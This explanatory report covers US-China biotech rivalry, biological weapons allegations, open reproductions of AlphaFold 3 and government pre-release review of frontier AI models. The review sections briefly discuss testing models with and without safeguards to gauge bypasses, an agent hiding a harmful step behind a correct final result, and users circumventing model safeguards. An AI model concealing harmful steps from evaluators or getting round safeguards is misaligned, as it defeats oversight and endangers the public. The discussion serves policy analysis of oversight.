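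In the same month as the commission's warning, the U.S. State Department (2025) judged that China probably cannot make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation, which is another reason to doubt that China dominates. The two assessments are compatible, because a country can run many drug trials on imported machines. A single ranking can mislead because trials, licensing deals and scientific papers measure how well a country discovers and tests medicines, not whether it can build its own instruments, let alone whether it wants weapons.

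The commission made 49 recommendations. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* highlights its call to invest at least $15 billion over five years. It also describes a bill, introduced after the commission's report came out, that would direct the president to coordinate federal work on biotechnology to promote security, productivity and competitiveness.

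Spread evenly over five years, $15 billion comes to $3 billion a year, or about 0.4 percent of a $700 billion defence budget. Even if all of it went to the military, the increase would fall far short of Wallace's threshold for an arms race. Judged by spending, this is a race for innovations, some of which have military uses.

The commission uses language closer to that of an arms race. The National Law Review quotes the commission's aim to "outrun" and "slow down" Beijing, which are different policies. The United States can outrun China by funding its own laboratories, which produces more medicines whatever China does, while slowing China down means holding back laboratories that might also have produced medicines.

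According to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns*, the commission pursues the second aim because it assumes that China is weaponising science, and so treats biotechnology as a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The commission asks readers to imagine that researchers in Shanghai discover a drug that effectively ends cancer, and that China withholds it from Americans during a crisis over Taiwan. The danger in this story is dependence on a foreign supplier. American factories that could make the drug would reduce that danger, but slowing the researchers in Shanghai would delay the cure for everyone, including Americans, without making the United States less dependent.

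In the basic race model, higher enmity leads to less safety. An American government that expected to buy a Chinese cancer drug would mind coming second much less than one that expected China to hoard it. By presenting Chinese success as a threat, the commission may strengthen the incentive to cut corners on safety, even though it proposes nothing reckless.

### American allegations and China's reply

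The United States also alleges that some Chinese military research may have a place in biological weapons. The State Department's annual report on arms-control treaties, published in April 2025 and covering 2024, distinguishes carefully between countries:

| Country | State Department's finding |
|---|---|
| Russia | Maintains an offensive biological weapons programme and violates the treaty |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and violates the treaty |
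| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes |
| China | Previously engaged in activities with potential weapons applications, which raises concerns about compliance |

In its finding on China, the department assesses that the country had an offensive biological weapons (BW) programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the treaty in 1984, so if this is right it broke the treaty for several years. The department does not allege that China has a programme now, only that it lacks the information to tell whether China eliminated the old one. It also says that Chinese military medical institutions carried out research in 2024 on toxins and biotechnology "with potential BW applications".

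The section on China has one sentence about AI, which says that China "probably is capable" of using publicly available AI tools to advance work related to biological weapons. It gives no evidence that China has done so. Many other countries are probably capable of the same, since the tools are public.

Outsiders can't check most of these findings, because the State Department publishes its conclusions but little of the evidence. The Washington Times (2024) cites one public source, a 2014 scientific article on the military potential of toxins, funded by a Chinese government foundation. A secret weapons project would be unlikely to appear in an open journal, and defensive researchers also need to know which toxins an enemy might use. Retelling can also make the allegations sound firmer. The Washington Times (2025) referred to China's "declared" Cold War programme, although the department complains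 that China has never disclosed one.

China rejects the allegations. In 2024 its embassy in Washington called the finding false and accused the United States of inventing threats as a pretext for containing other countries. At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's regular press conference on April 25, 2025, spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of concocting the report "in disregard of facts". He was responding to the whole report and did not mention biology or toxin research.

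In *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs maintains that China has always met its obligations, has filed a declaration every year since 1989 and prohibits biological weapons in domestic law. The ministry also wants a verification mechanism, which it calls the most effective way to ensure compliance and build trust. But The Washington Times (2022) reports that the State Department complained that Chinese officials had refused, for the second year in a row, to meet and discuss its concerns.

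Chinese officials make similar demands of the United States. China Daily, a state-run newspaper, reports that China's foreign ministry called on Washington to explain its "bio-military activities" and to stop being the only country to oppose multilateral verification. The ministry was responding to Russian claims about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Cross and Carus call these claims disinformation, and Fortune (2022) reports a British assessment that Russia was probably amplifying them to justify its invasion.

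The accusations from each side are not equally credible, but they affect the people who run defensive research in similar ways. American and Chinese biodefence scientists both work for governments whose rivals suspect them, and neither group can easily prove the suspicion wrong. Each government can also cite the other's accusations as a reason to keep its work secret, which makes the suspicion harder to dispel.

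### Cross and Carus on a biological arms race

Cross and Carus consider a build-up of biological weapons highly unlikely, despite the suspicion between states and the fact that AI is making biological design easier. They reject what they call technological determinism, the idea that states will build a weapon because technology has made it possible. Only about two dozen countries have organised biological weapons programmes since 1900, and no more than ten were active at once, with the peak in the late 1970s. The current American list of countries with programmes has two, or four if Iran and China are included. Biology advanced enormously over the same period, so the number should have risen if better technology were enough.

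Cross and Carus give most weight to military usefulness. Armies have almost never used biological weapons, and the smaller attacks had little or no effect. A contagious agent could spread back to the country that released it, and COVID-19 has reminded governments how unpredictable a pandemic is. The United States, the United Kingdom and France gave up their biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones. A biological arsenal also can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it, and a state that announced one would be admitting that it had broken the treaty.

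States would also find it hard to run an arms race in biological weapons, because they can't count each other's weapons. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany could compare battleships, but a state with a large biological weapons programme tends to rely on factories that could fill weapons in wartime instead of keeping a stockpile, so a rival could never tell whether it had caught up.

Bureaucracy can promote or hinder a weapons programme. Influential scientists championed several past programmes with only a vague idea of how soldiers would use the results, and some programmes had to look for a military purpose after they had started. A programme can therefore begin without a strong strategic reason, but to become militarily useful it needs money, facilities, experienced staff and political support over many years. An AI model that suggests a design provides none of these. Most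 past programmes had fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon.

Cross and Carus found no evidence that a decade of Russian accusations against the United States and other countries had started any weapons programmes. This suggests that suspicion alone is not enough to start one, but it is a weak test of the security dilemma because most governments outside Russia's circle of allies did not believe the accusations. A state that discovered convincing evidence of a rival's weapons might react very differently.

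Secrecy also weakens the argument. Cross and Carus count programmes to show that interest has fallen, yet they stress that intelligence agencies can hardly detect a small covert programme and badly underestimated the enormous Soviet one. Their count is therefore a minimum. It still has some value as evidence, since past programmes have tended to come to light eventually, but it could easily omit a programme begun in the past few years.

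Campaigners have failed to persuade governments that engineered pandemics are an existential threat, and Cross and Carus take this as further support for the view that a large deliberate release is improbable. That inference seems mistaken, because governments can ignore a real danger, as they did before COVID-19.

Biological weapons have been unattractive to states partly because they are hard to control. A state might reconsider if AI helped it design a more predictable agent. Published research, including the work on AI-designed phages, is nowhere near this. The argument that biological weapons have too little military use to be worth developing is therefore strong today, but it would weaken if they became easier to control.

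Cross and Carus describe a threat from "persistent problem actors" rather than a general rush for weapons, according to a summary by the Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They expect states to use biological agents mainly for assassination, sabotage and attacks on crops or livestock, where the attacker can deny responsibility. Such attacks are unlikely to set off an arms race because other countries may never find out about them.

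Their conclusion applies only to weapons programmes. Competition to build better vaccines and design tools could spread dangerous capabilities to terrorists or careless laboratories even if no government wanted biological weapons.

### Whether to compete hard

One argument for competing hard is that it can benefit patients. A drug that an American laboratory discovers can save lives in China too, and a government worried about its rival may fund research that it would otherwise neglect. In The Hill's *America can't afford to fall behind China in the race for biotech*, a member of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology argues that biotechnology combined with AI will transform health, farming and defence within a decade. The Federation of American Scientists, which is outside government, endorses the commission's recommendations in its *Position on National Security Commission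 on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025) and expects them to benefit both the economy and society.

Supporters can also argue that the leading country shapes the rules, because foreign laboratories that buy its equipment and sell into its market have a reason to follow its safety standards. This is plausible, but a country can influence how scientists behave without leading the whole field. In 2021, for example, Chinese scientists and foreign colleagues agreed on a code of conduct, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the World Health Organization later incorporated them into its own guidance.

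Deterrence is another reason for states to compete, provided they compete in defence. A country that can identify a new disease within days and produce a vaccine within months is a poor target, because an attack would achieve less. This kind of deterrence doesn't require secrecy or weapons. It can even help the rival, since a faster vaccine also protects people abroad if the country that makes it shares it.

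Critics of the race framing worry more about what governments will excuse in order to win than about vaccines. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* warned in 2021 that the perception of an arms race could by itself lead militaries to cut corners on testing. MINT's literature survey, *AI in War and by the Military*, describes a stronger version of this argument by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. He thinks the story of an American race with China to human-level AI is largely a Western one, but that it could come true if it persuades governments to relax safety and speed up military use. He says Chinese public statements focus more on economic modernisation. But public statements don't always reflect what a government is doing, as the Soviet Union's signature on the 1972 treaty shows.

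The Soviet case partly supports the critics, since a false belief about a rival probably made a real weapons programme larger. It also supports the hawks, because the Soviet Union expanded its weapons after the United States gave up its own. A government that trusted every rival's denials in 1975 would have been badly wrong, but answering every suspicion with secret research would have given its rivals good reason to do the same.

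Most of the commission's proposals avoid this trap because a rival can easily see spending on factories, training and civilian research, and is unlikely to mistake it for weapons work. Secret work on dangerous microbes is the most likely to start a spiral and does the least for patients. Some contact continues despite the rivalry. NTI, an American non-profit, and CACDA, a Chinese arms-control association, jointly called for cooperation to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from misusing biology (NTI and CACDA, 2026).

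The attempt to slow China down also depends on China being unable to quickly reproduce what the United States withholds. If China could do so, a hostile policy would harm the United States diplomatically and gain it only a few months.

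## How followers reproduce what a leader withholds

In May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 without its code. Within six months, other developers had released models based on the same design. The episode gives some idea of how long a leader can keep a biological capability to itself, and who funds the work that ends its monopoly.

### The dispute over AlphaFold 3

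AlphaFold 3 was less open than biologists were used to. AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, came with code and weights (the trained parameters), and other groups adapted it to design new proteins. AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, but when *Nature* published the paper on 8 May, outsiders could use the model only through a website that allowed ten predictions a day, for non-commercial work only.

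The AlphaFold3 website accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so a chemist could not try a new drug candidate on it. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter to *Nature*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected that this made one of the AlphaFold3 paper's central claims impossible to test. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm's steps, but Wankowicz and her co-authors expected that turning it into a working program would take months.

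More than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of May, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. DeepMind doubled the daily limit and, after the first 500 signatures, promised to release the model for academic use within six months, so the protest probably had some effect.

DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and weights on 11 November 2024. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind open sources AlphaFold 3* explains that anyone could download the code, but researchers needed Google's permission to get the weights, without which the code can't make useful predictions. Only non-commercial organisations, such as universities and government bodies, may use the weights, and they may not fine-tune the model or train another model to imitate it. The conditions still applied in 2026, when *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* made its AlphaFold 3 predictions available for non-commercial use but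 had to refer readers to DeepMind for the weights.

### Why DeepMind held the model back

DeepMind's clearest reason for restricting access to AlphaFold 3 was commercial. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* recounts that Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, told *Nature* the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's drug-discovery business. Isomorphic has agreements with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson that could be worth billions of pounds, and a free AlphaFold 3 would have given its competitors the same tool.

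The journal was the one that suggested safety played a part. Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor in chief, told Retraction Watch, in *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), that the journal considers biosecurity when deciding whether authors must share their code. But John Jumper, one of AlphaFold 3's senior authors, reportedly said that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risks. An opinion article in Undark, a science magazine, noted that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as a reason for limiting access.

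AlphaFold 3 is therefore evidence of how rivals respond to a commercial restriction. Some might have been slower to copy a model if its developer had persuaded them it was dangerous.

### The reproductions

Followers began with the training details in the AlphaFold 3 paper. Chai Discovery, a start-up, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released models within months. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then published Boltz-1 under an open licence in the same month that DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's weights to academics.

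| Date | Release | Months after AlphaFold 3 | What it offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Chai-1 | 4 | A partial reproduction |
| November 2024 | AlphaFold 3 weights | 6 | The original, for approved non-commercial users |
| November 2024 | Boltz-1 | 6 | An openly licensed reproduction |
| June 2025 | Boltz-2 | 13 | Predictions of how strongly a drug binds, as well as structures |
| October 2025 | OpenFold3 preview | 17 | A preview from a project that also publishes its training data and code |

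OpenFold was slowest partly because it set out to reproduce the most. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 3 on tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's predictions as well as on experimental data, so OpenFold had to generate an equivalent set of predictions. By December 2025 the project had used about $17 million worth of donated computing power. Mohammed AlQuraishi, the Columbia University biologist who co-founded it, estimated that the dataset had cost about $15 million to make.

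AlQuraishi's motives were mainly scientific. He wanted to study where such models fail and to train new variants, which he couldn't do without the weights. He had also worried since 2018, when the first AlphaFold won a prediction contest, that companies would take over the field and leave academics with "mere breadcrumbs". He later told Understanding AI that watching language models become more restricted had made him "more of a true open source advocate".

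The drug companies that fund OpenFold have commercial motives. They didn't want to depend on Google, and their support gets them early access to the models and a say in research priorities. Split 37 ways, $17 million is about $460,000 each, less than a licence from a supplier such as Isomorphic costs. DeepMind had barred commercial users from AlphaFold 3, which gave the companies best able to pay for a substitute a reason to fund one.

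A follower may become less willing to publish once it has something to sell. Chai now charges drug companies for its models, and Chai Discovery (2026) announced that the pharmaceutical company GSK had signed up after testing Chai's designs in its own laboratories. Boltz became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and said it would keep its models open and earn money from services. But Excelra, which supplies Boltz with data on drug-like molecules, described Boltz's models as "open and proprietary" in a November 2026 press release.

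### Open and closed models in 2026

By early 2026 the open models had come close to AlphaFold 3 overall, but the leader had a newer system. In February, Isomorphic Labs (2026) presented its Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE, which it keeps for itself and its partners. The company claims that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins unlike those in its training data. It published a 27-page report on the results but little about the method. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi called the system a major advance but complained that "we know nothing of the details".

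A model described as "close to AlphaFold 3" can still be far behind it on some tasks. By Isomorphic's figures, IsoDDE produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2 on a hard set of antibodies and their targets. Those ratios imply that a year and a half after other developers had begun to reproduce AlphaFold 3, it still produced about 8.6 times as many high-quality predictions as Boltz-2 on that test. Boltz-2 could meanwhile predict how strongly a drug binds, which AlphaFold 3 could not.

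In July 2026, about five months after IsoDDE, Aureka AI Research released OpenDDE with its code and weights. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) claims that OpenDDE predicts structures as accurately as IsoDDE. On 164 recently published antibody complexes, OpenDDE got 66.4 percent of the interfaces at least roughly right, compared with 25 percent for Boltz-1, 21.9 percent for OpenFold3, and 51 percent for ESMFold2, an open model that the research organisation Biohub (2026) had released in May.

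The evidence that OpenDDE matches IsoDDE is weaker than the evidence that it outperforms other open models. The paper's own comparison of model sizes and results shows a remaining gap to IsoDDE, and outsiders can't measure that gap because they can't run IsoDDE. OpenDDE also covers only structure prediction so far, while IsoDDE also predicts binding strength and finds places on a protein where a drug could attach. At most, OpenDDE reproduced one part of IsoDDE in five months.

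It did so even though Isomorphic had kept its method secret. One reason may be that OpenDDE's developers could start from earlier open models, including OpenFold3, and so had less to invent. They also learned from Isomorphic's report which improvements were possible. Max Jaderberg, the company's president, hoped the report would "galvanize" other teams.

Private data could make the next model harder to copy, but Gabriele Corso of Boltz doubts that it was essential to IsoDDE, because his own team was still making gains with public data. Public data is also growing. Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, reports that in August 2026 the OpenBind project released an open model and 717 new structures of proteins bound to small molecules. But drug companies hold hundreds of thousands of unpublished structures, and the company Apheris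 is helping some of OpenFold's members draw on such data to train a version that only they can use.

### How long the lag lasts

Estimates for general-purpose models fall in a similar range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts open-weight models about four months behind the frontier in general capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimates a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Neither figure measures biology, and an open-weight model could match the frontier in writing software but be well behind it in virology, or the reverse.

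Followers took four to 17 months to reproduce AlphaFold 3, a structure prediction model, depending on how complete a reproduction has to be. That range doesn't apply to other biological work, such as designing genomes or working out why an experiment failed, where followers may have less data or no detailed paper to copy.

All these figures also start from the leader's public announcement, but companies use new models internally before announcing them, so the full lag is longer. Followers tend to tune their models to the tests that everyone reports, so a model that matches the leader's on those tests may still be worse at the work that drug companies or attackers want to do.

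General-purpose agents could shorten the lag. The Frontier Model Forum is concerned that agents may increasingly be able to approximate parts of restricted biological tools using published research and public software, and it wants developers to test for this ability. OpenFold's accounts suggest that agents would help most with programming. Wankowicz and her colleagues expected months of it, and an agent might now do that work much faster. But most of OpenFold's spending went on data, and an agent would still need computing power to generate it. Someone who wanted only one narrow function might need far less programming and data.

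### What a firm gains by withholding

A simple calculation shows why the lag matters so much. Suppose a firm withholds a model for T months and a follower releases an equivalent after L months. While nobody else offers the model, withholding it averts harm worth h a month but also costs users benefits worth b a month. The firm suffers a one-off competitive loss of K. The net value of withholding is

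(h − b) × min(T, L) − K.

Only the shorter of T and L counts, because withholding changes nothing once either the firm or the follower has released. In an invented example with h = 5, b = 2, K = 9 and T = 6, a lag of 12 months gives (5 − 2) × 6 − 9 = 9, so withholding is worthwhile. A lag of two months gives (5 − 2) × 2 − 9 = −3, so it is not. The break-even lag is three months.

The formula assumes that the follower's model is an equal substitute for both attackers and legitimate users, but antibody prediction has shown that a substitute can be far from equal. Suppose the follower's model arrives after two months but causes only half the harm and provides only half the benefit. Withholding then still gains 1.5 a month for the remaining four months, or 6 in total, which raises the result from −3 to 3.

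K is a loss to the firm, but much of it may be a gain to a competitor, and customers who switch suppliers lose little. If the public's calculation leaves K out entirely, even the two-month delay is worth 6. The firm, however, bears all of K, while most of the averted harm would have fallen on strangers, so it may refuse to withhold a model even when withholding it would leave the public better off.

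None of this helps if b is larger than h. Jumper's assessment of AlphaFold 3 implied that b was much larger. If so, withholding the model for safety would have done more damage the longer it lasted.

### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Developers often argue that holding a model back is pointless because a competitor will release a similar one. OpenAI and Anthropic's conditional safety commitments rest partly on this idea. *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* (Goldsmith, 2026) gives it some support, reporting that many laboratories abroad have not committed to the same standards on biological risk as those two companies. It doesn't give the number of these laboratories or measure how capable their models are.

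The argument against withholding holds when the follower is close behind, will release its model regardless of what the leader does, and has a model that is as useful to an attacker as the leader's. A competitor that sells access to a model with strong safeguards doesn't meet the last condition, even if its model is just as capable. The argument also has to specify when the follower will release. "Someone will release this eventually" is true of almost any technology, but the release could be several years away, and withholding could avert a great deal of harm in that time.

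The expectation that someone else will release a model can be self-fulfilling when the other developer reasons the same way. Suppose two firms could each release the model in the example, no other developer could do so for a year, and both firms care about harm to the public. If each expects the other to release in two months, withholding is worth −3 and both release. If each expects the other to hold back, the lag is 12 months, withholding is worth at least 9, and both hold back. It may be worth more than 9 because neither firm would lose customers to the other. In either case, each firm would have predicted its rival's decision correctly.

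A leader that complains about how quickly others catch up also influences their speed. Chai and ByteDance built their models from details that DeepMind had published, and publishing a full method makes imitation faster. But refusing access to drug companies also helped to create a well-funded open alternative. A leader with a truly dangerous model might keep its lead longer by serving legitimate users while saying little about the method, since fewer of those users would then need a replacement.

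Goldsmith instead thinks the risk of foreign releases gives China and the United States a shared interest in common norms for open models, because such models could help terrorists attack any country. If the two countries agreed on norms, the foreign follower that American developers have in mind might not release its model.

Even when a follower is certain to arrive soon, a short delay can be valuable if defenders use it to prepare. The months just after a release are likely to be the most dangerous, because defenders have not yet adapted. Suppose defences take two months to build and harm would run at 8 a month until they are ready. With a two-month lag, withholding is now worth (8 − 2) × 2 − 9 = 3, rather than the earlier −3. This works only if defenders know what is coming and start at once. If they wait for the public release, the delay only postpones the dangerous months.

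Anthropic tried something like this when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to vetted cybersecurity partners through Project Glasswing. Teran notes that reports of unauthorised access appeared within days, so a leader can't count on even a short delay. Teran also warns that biological vulnerabilities are drastically harder to patch than software. A few months may be enough to update the programs that check DNA orders, but a new vaccine still has to go through trials and manufacture. The same lag between leader and followers therefore gives less protection in biology than in computer security, unless work on the defences began well before the model existed.

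## Government review of models before release

In a pre-release review, government officials test a model in the weeks before its launch. Depending on the law, they may advise the developer, set conditions or block the release. The government learns what the model can do, so defenders can start work before the model is public. Review also addresses a weakness of company thresholds, which leave developers to judge their own models even though they stand to lose from an unfavourable result.

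### How a review works

Officials first have to decide which models to test. They can set a threshold for the computing power used in training, as a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would do. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* gives the bill's threshold as 10^26 operations, which only frontier models reach. A developer knows how much computing power a model will use before training ends, so there is little to dispute. But specialised biology models need far less computing power and would escape review. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Donald Trump later revoked, addressed this with a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

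Officials can instead measure what a model can do. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A capability threshold tracks danger more closely than computing power does, but officials have to test a model before they know whether it meets the threshold.

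Testers learn most if they receive the model both with and without its safeguards. They can use the version without safeguards to find out what an attacker could do after bypassing them, and the normal version to find out how hard bypassing them would be. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, officials could also demand the code, training data and weights. Handing over the weights creates a security risk, because anyone who stole them from a government computer could run the model without restrictions.

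The tests can include exam questions, longer tasks for agents, attempts to defeat the safeguards and trials with human users. Checking only the final answer can mislead testers. In Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake along the way. He warns that testers would miss it unless they looked at every step. An agent that gives a sensible summary of a biology project might likewise have ordered the wrong materials, or dangerous ones.

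A review also needs rules for who sees the result and what happens if the model does badly. The June order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and leaves the decision to release with the developer. A stricter proposal, the American AI Security Act, would generally make release depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but the developer could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from delays, but an understaffed agency would let models through untested.

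### Why biology is harder to test than hacking

To test hacking ability, officials can build a copy of a company's network on isolated computers and tell the model to break in. They can see whether it succeeded and repeat the test hundreds of times overnight. These tests carry some risk, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, but engineers can repair a damaged network. If a biological test released a virus, nobody could recall it once it began to spread.

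Biology has no equivalent of the isolated network, so testers use substitutes such as written questions, planning exercises and laboratory work with harmless organisms. They have to guess how well success at these predicts the ability to make a weapon. Some laboratory substitutes carry a risk of accidents. A good set of questions can also be hazardous because it shows which steps matter most, so testers may be unable to publish it for other scientists to check.

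New designs are especially hard to judge. King and colleagues had to make and test their AI-written phage genomes to find out which ones worked. If a model under review produced a design for a virus that infects people, officials could not safely make and test it.

Laboratory trials are also slow. The novices in the 2025 trial worked for eight weeks, so a 30-day review would have ended just over halfway through. The American AI Security Act would allow a 30-day extension, but that would leave only four of the 60 days to recruit and train the participants and analyse the results.

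The trial would also need many more participants to give a clear answer. The success rate without AI was 6.6 percent. By the standard formula for comparing two groups, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The total would be roughly four times the number of people who took part in 2025.

A short biology review has to rely on computer-based tests and the findings of earlier laboratory studies. Governments could make the tests more informative by continuously running laboratory trials with models that are already public, and checking which tests best predict what people achieve in the laboratory. Officials would then need only those tests to review a new model. This would work less well for a model with capabilities no earlier model had, which is when review matters most.

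### The order of June 2026

American officials were already testing models for biological risks before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, had voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models before release. This testing began under Biden and, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

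In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and the White House became more interested in seeing such models early. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of an executive order would have made review mandatory. The draft that reached the president made it voluntary and gave the government 90 days.

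Trump planned to sign that draft on 21 May but called it off a few hours beforehand. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited leading AI executives to the ceremony. The newsletter post *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as saying he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China in AI. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026), a note from a lobbying firm, adds that he reportedly acted after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

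The order that Trump signed on 2 June cut the 90 days to a maximum of 30. Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference between the two versions. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that Sacks said "in the AI race, every day counts" and called the change "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

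His reasoning depends on companies doing other things during the review. A company that has finished training a model still needs time for its own tests, customer trials and marketing. If that takes p days and a review of r days runs alongside it, the review adds

max(0, r − p)

days to the release date. For a company that needs 40 days, a 30-day review adds nothing and a 90-day review adds 50. That is longer than the usual gap of about six weeks between OpenAI's GPT-5 releases. Sacks expected the framework to apply only to models with a large jump in hacking ability, and not to every new version, so companies would not face such a delay each time.

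This is unusually direct evidence that competition weakened a restraint. The president gave the country's lead as his reason for refusing the draft, and the time allowed for review then fell by two-thirds, to 30 days. Competition was probably not the only reason. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation, and some of those opposed to regulation would have objected even without a Chinese rival.

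The order's threshold concerns only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was excellent at virology but ordinary at hacking would not qualify. GPT-Rosalind might therefore fall outside the order, though CAISI could still test it by agreement. If the order did cover biology, the shorter review period would matter more there than for hacking, because an eight-week laboratory trial would fit into 90 days but not into 30. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or permits.

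### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government still had other ways to control a release. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it was disabling Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving a government directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The government was reportedly concerned about hacking rather than biology, and feared that users could get round the safeguards and misuse the models.

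Officials did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has used such letters fairly often to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The directive was unprecedented in barring every foreign national from a product that previously needed no licence.

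The suspension lasted until 30 June. Anthropic maintained that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. If so, its competitors kept selling models with similar flaws for 18 days while Anthropic could not sell its best ones. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, and the government published nothing that would let outsiders check it. Some observers suspected that officials had singled the company out, because the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February, but nobody has shown that this was the motive.

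A review before launch might have been less disruptive, since officials could have raised the concern before customers depended on the models. That assumes the testers would have found the problem in time. Officials could act after launch only because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. Advance review is therefore most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

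### A secret framework and a voluntary accord

The administration finished the framework for voluntary reviews by the beginning of August but kept it confidential. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* describes a meeting at which officials briefed a handful of companies and told them the framework would stay private. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI disclosed that it had submitted its Astra model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive", but without the results, his comment is little evidence of how thorough the testing was.

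On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document commits the companies to "four layers of controls and audits", which include internal evaluations, an external auditor and reviews by the board of directors. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Courts cannot enforce a moral obligation, and the accord does not require companies to wait for an auditor's approval before releasing a model.

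In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal work on AI. The other leaders he named came from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none of them ran a health agency.

CAISI was meanwhile losing staff and its independence from the White House. It had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent leader, had an annual budget of $10 million and had stopped publishing its research. One director had lost the job within days of being hired. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House because, a White House official said, coordination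 with the Commerce Department was poor. Critics feared that political staff could alter or suppress findings about bioweapons and other risks. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

The signatories of the accord met administration officials again on 3 December. According to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the companies are to hire external auditors by the end of December and announce a timetable by then for technical controls that monitor models in areas "including cybersecurity and biosecurity". They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report, says an independent committee overseeing the internal teams is to meet by the end of January.

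The mention of biosecurity is new, but the stated aim of these controls is to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Controls that only detect models behaving unexpectedly would miss a person who asks for help with a dangerous virus, because that person is using the model in an ordinary way for a harmful purpose.

### Calls for mandatory testing

In November several people in and around Congress pressed for stronger powers. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could assist with chemical,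 biological or radiological weapons or serious cyberattacks. Developers would also have to resubmit a model before deploying a substantially changed version.

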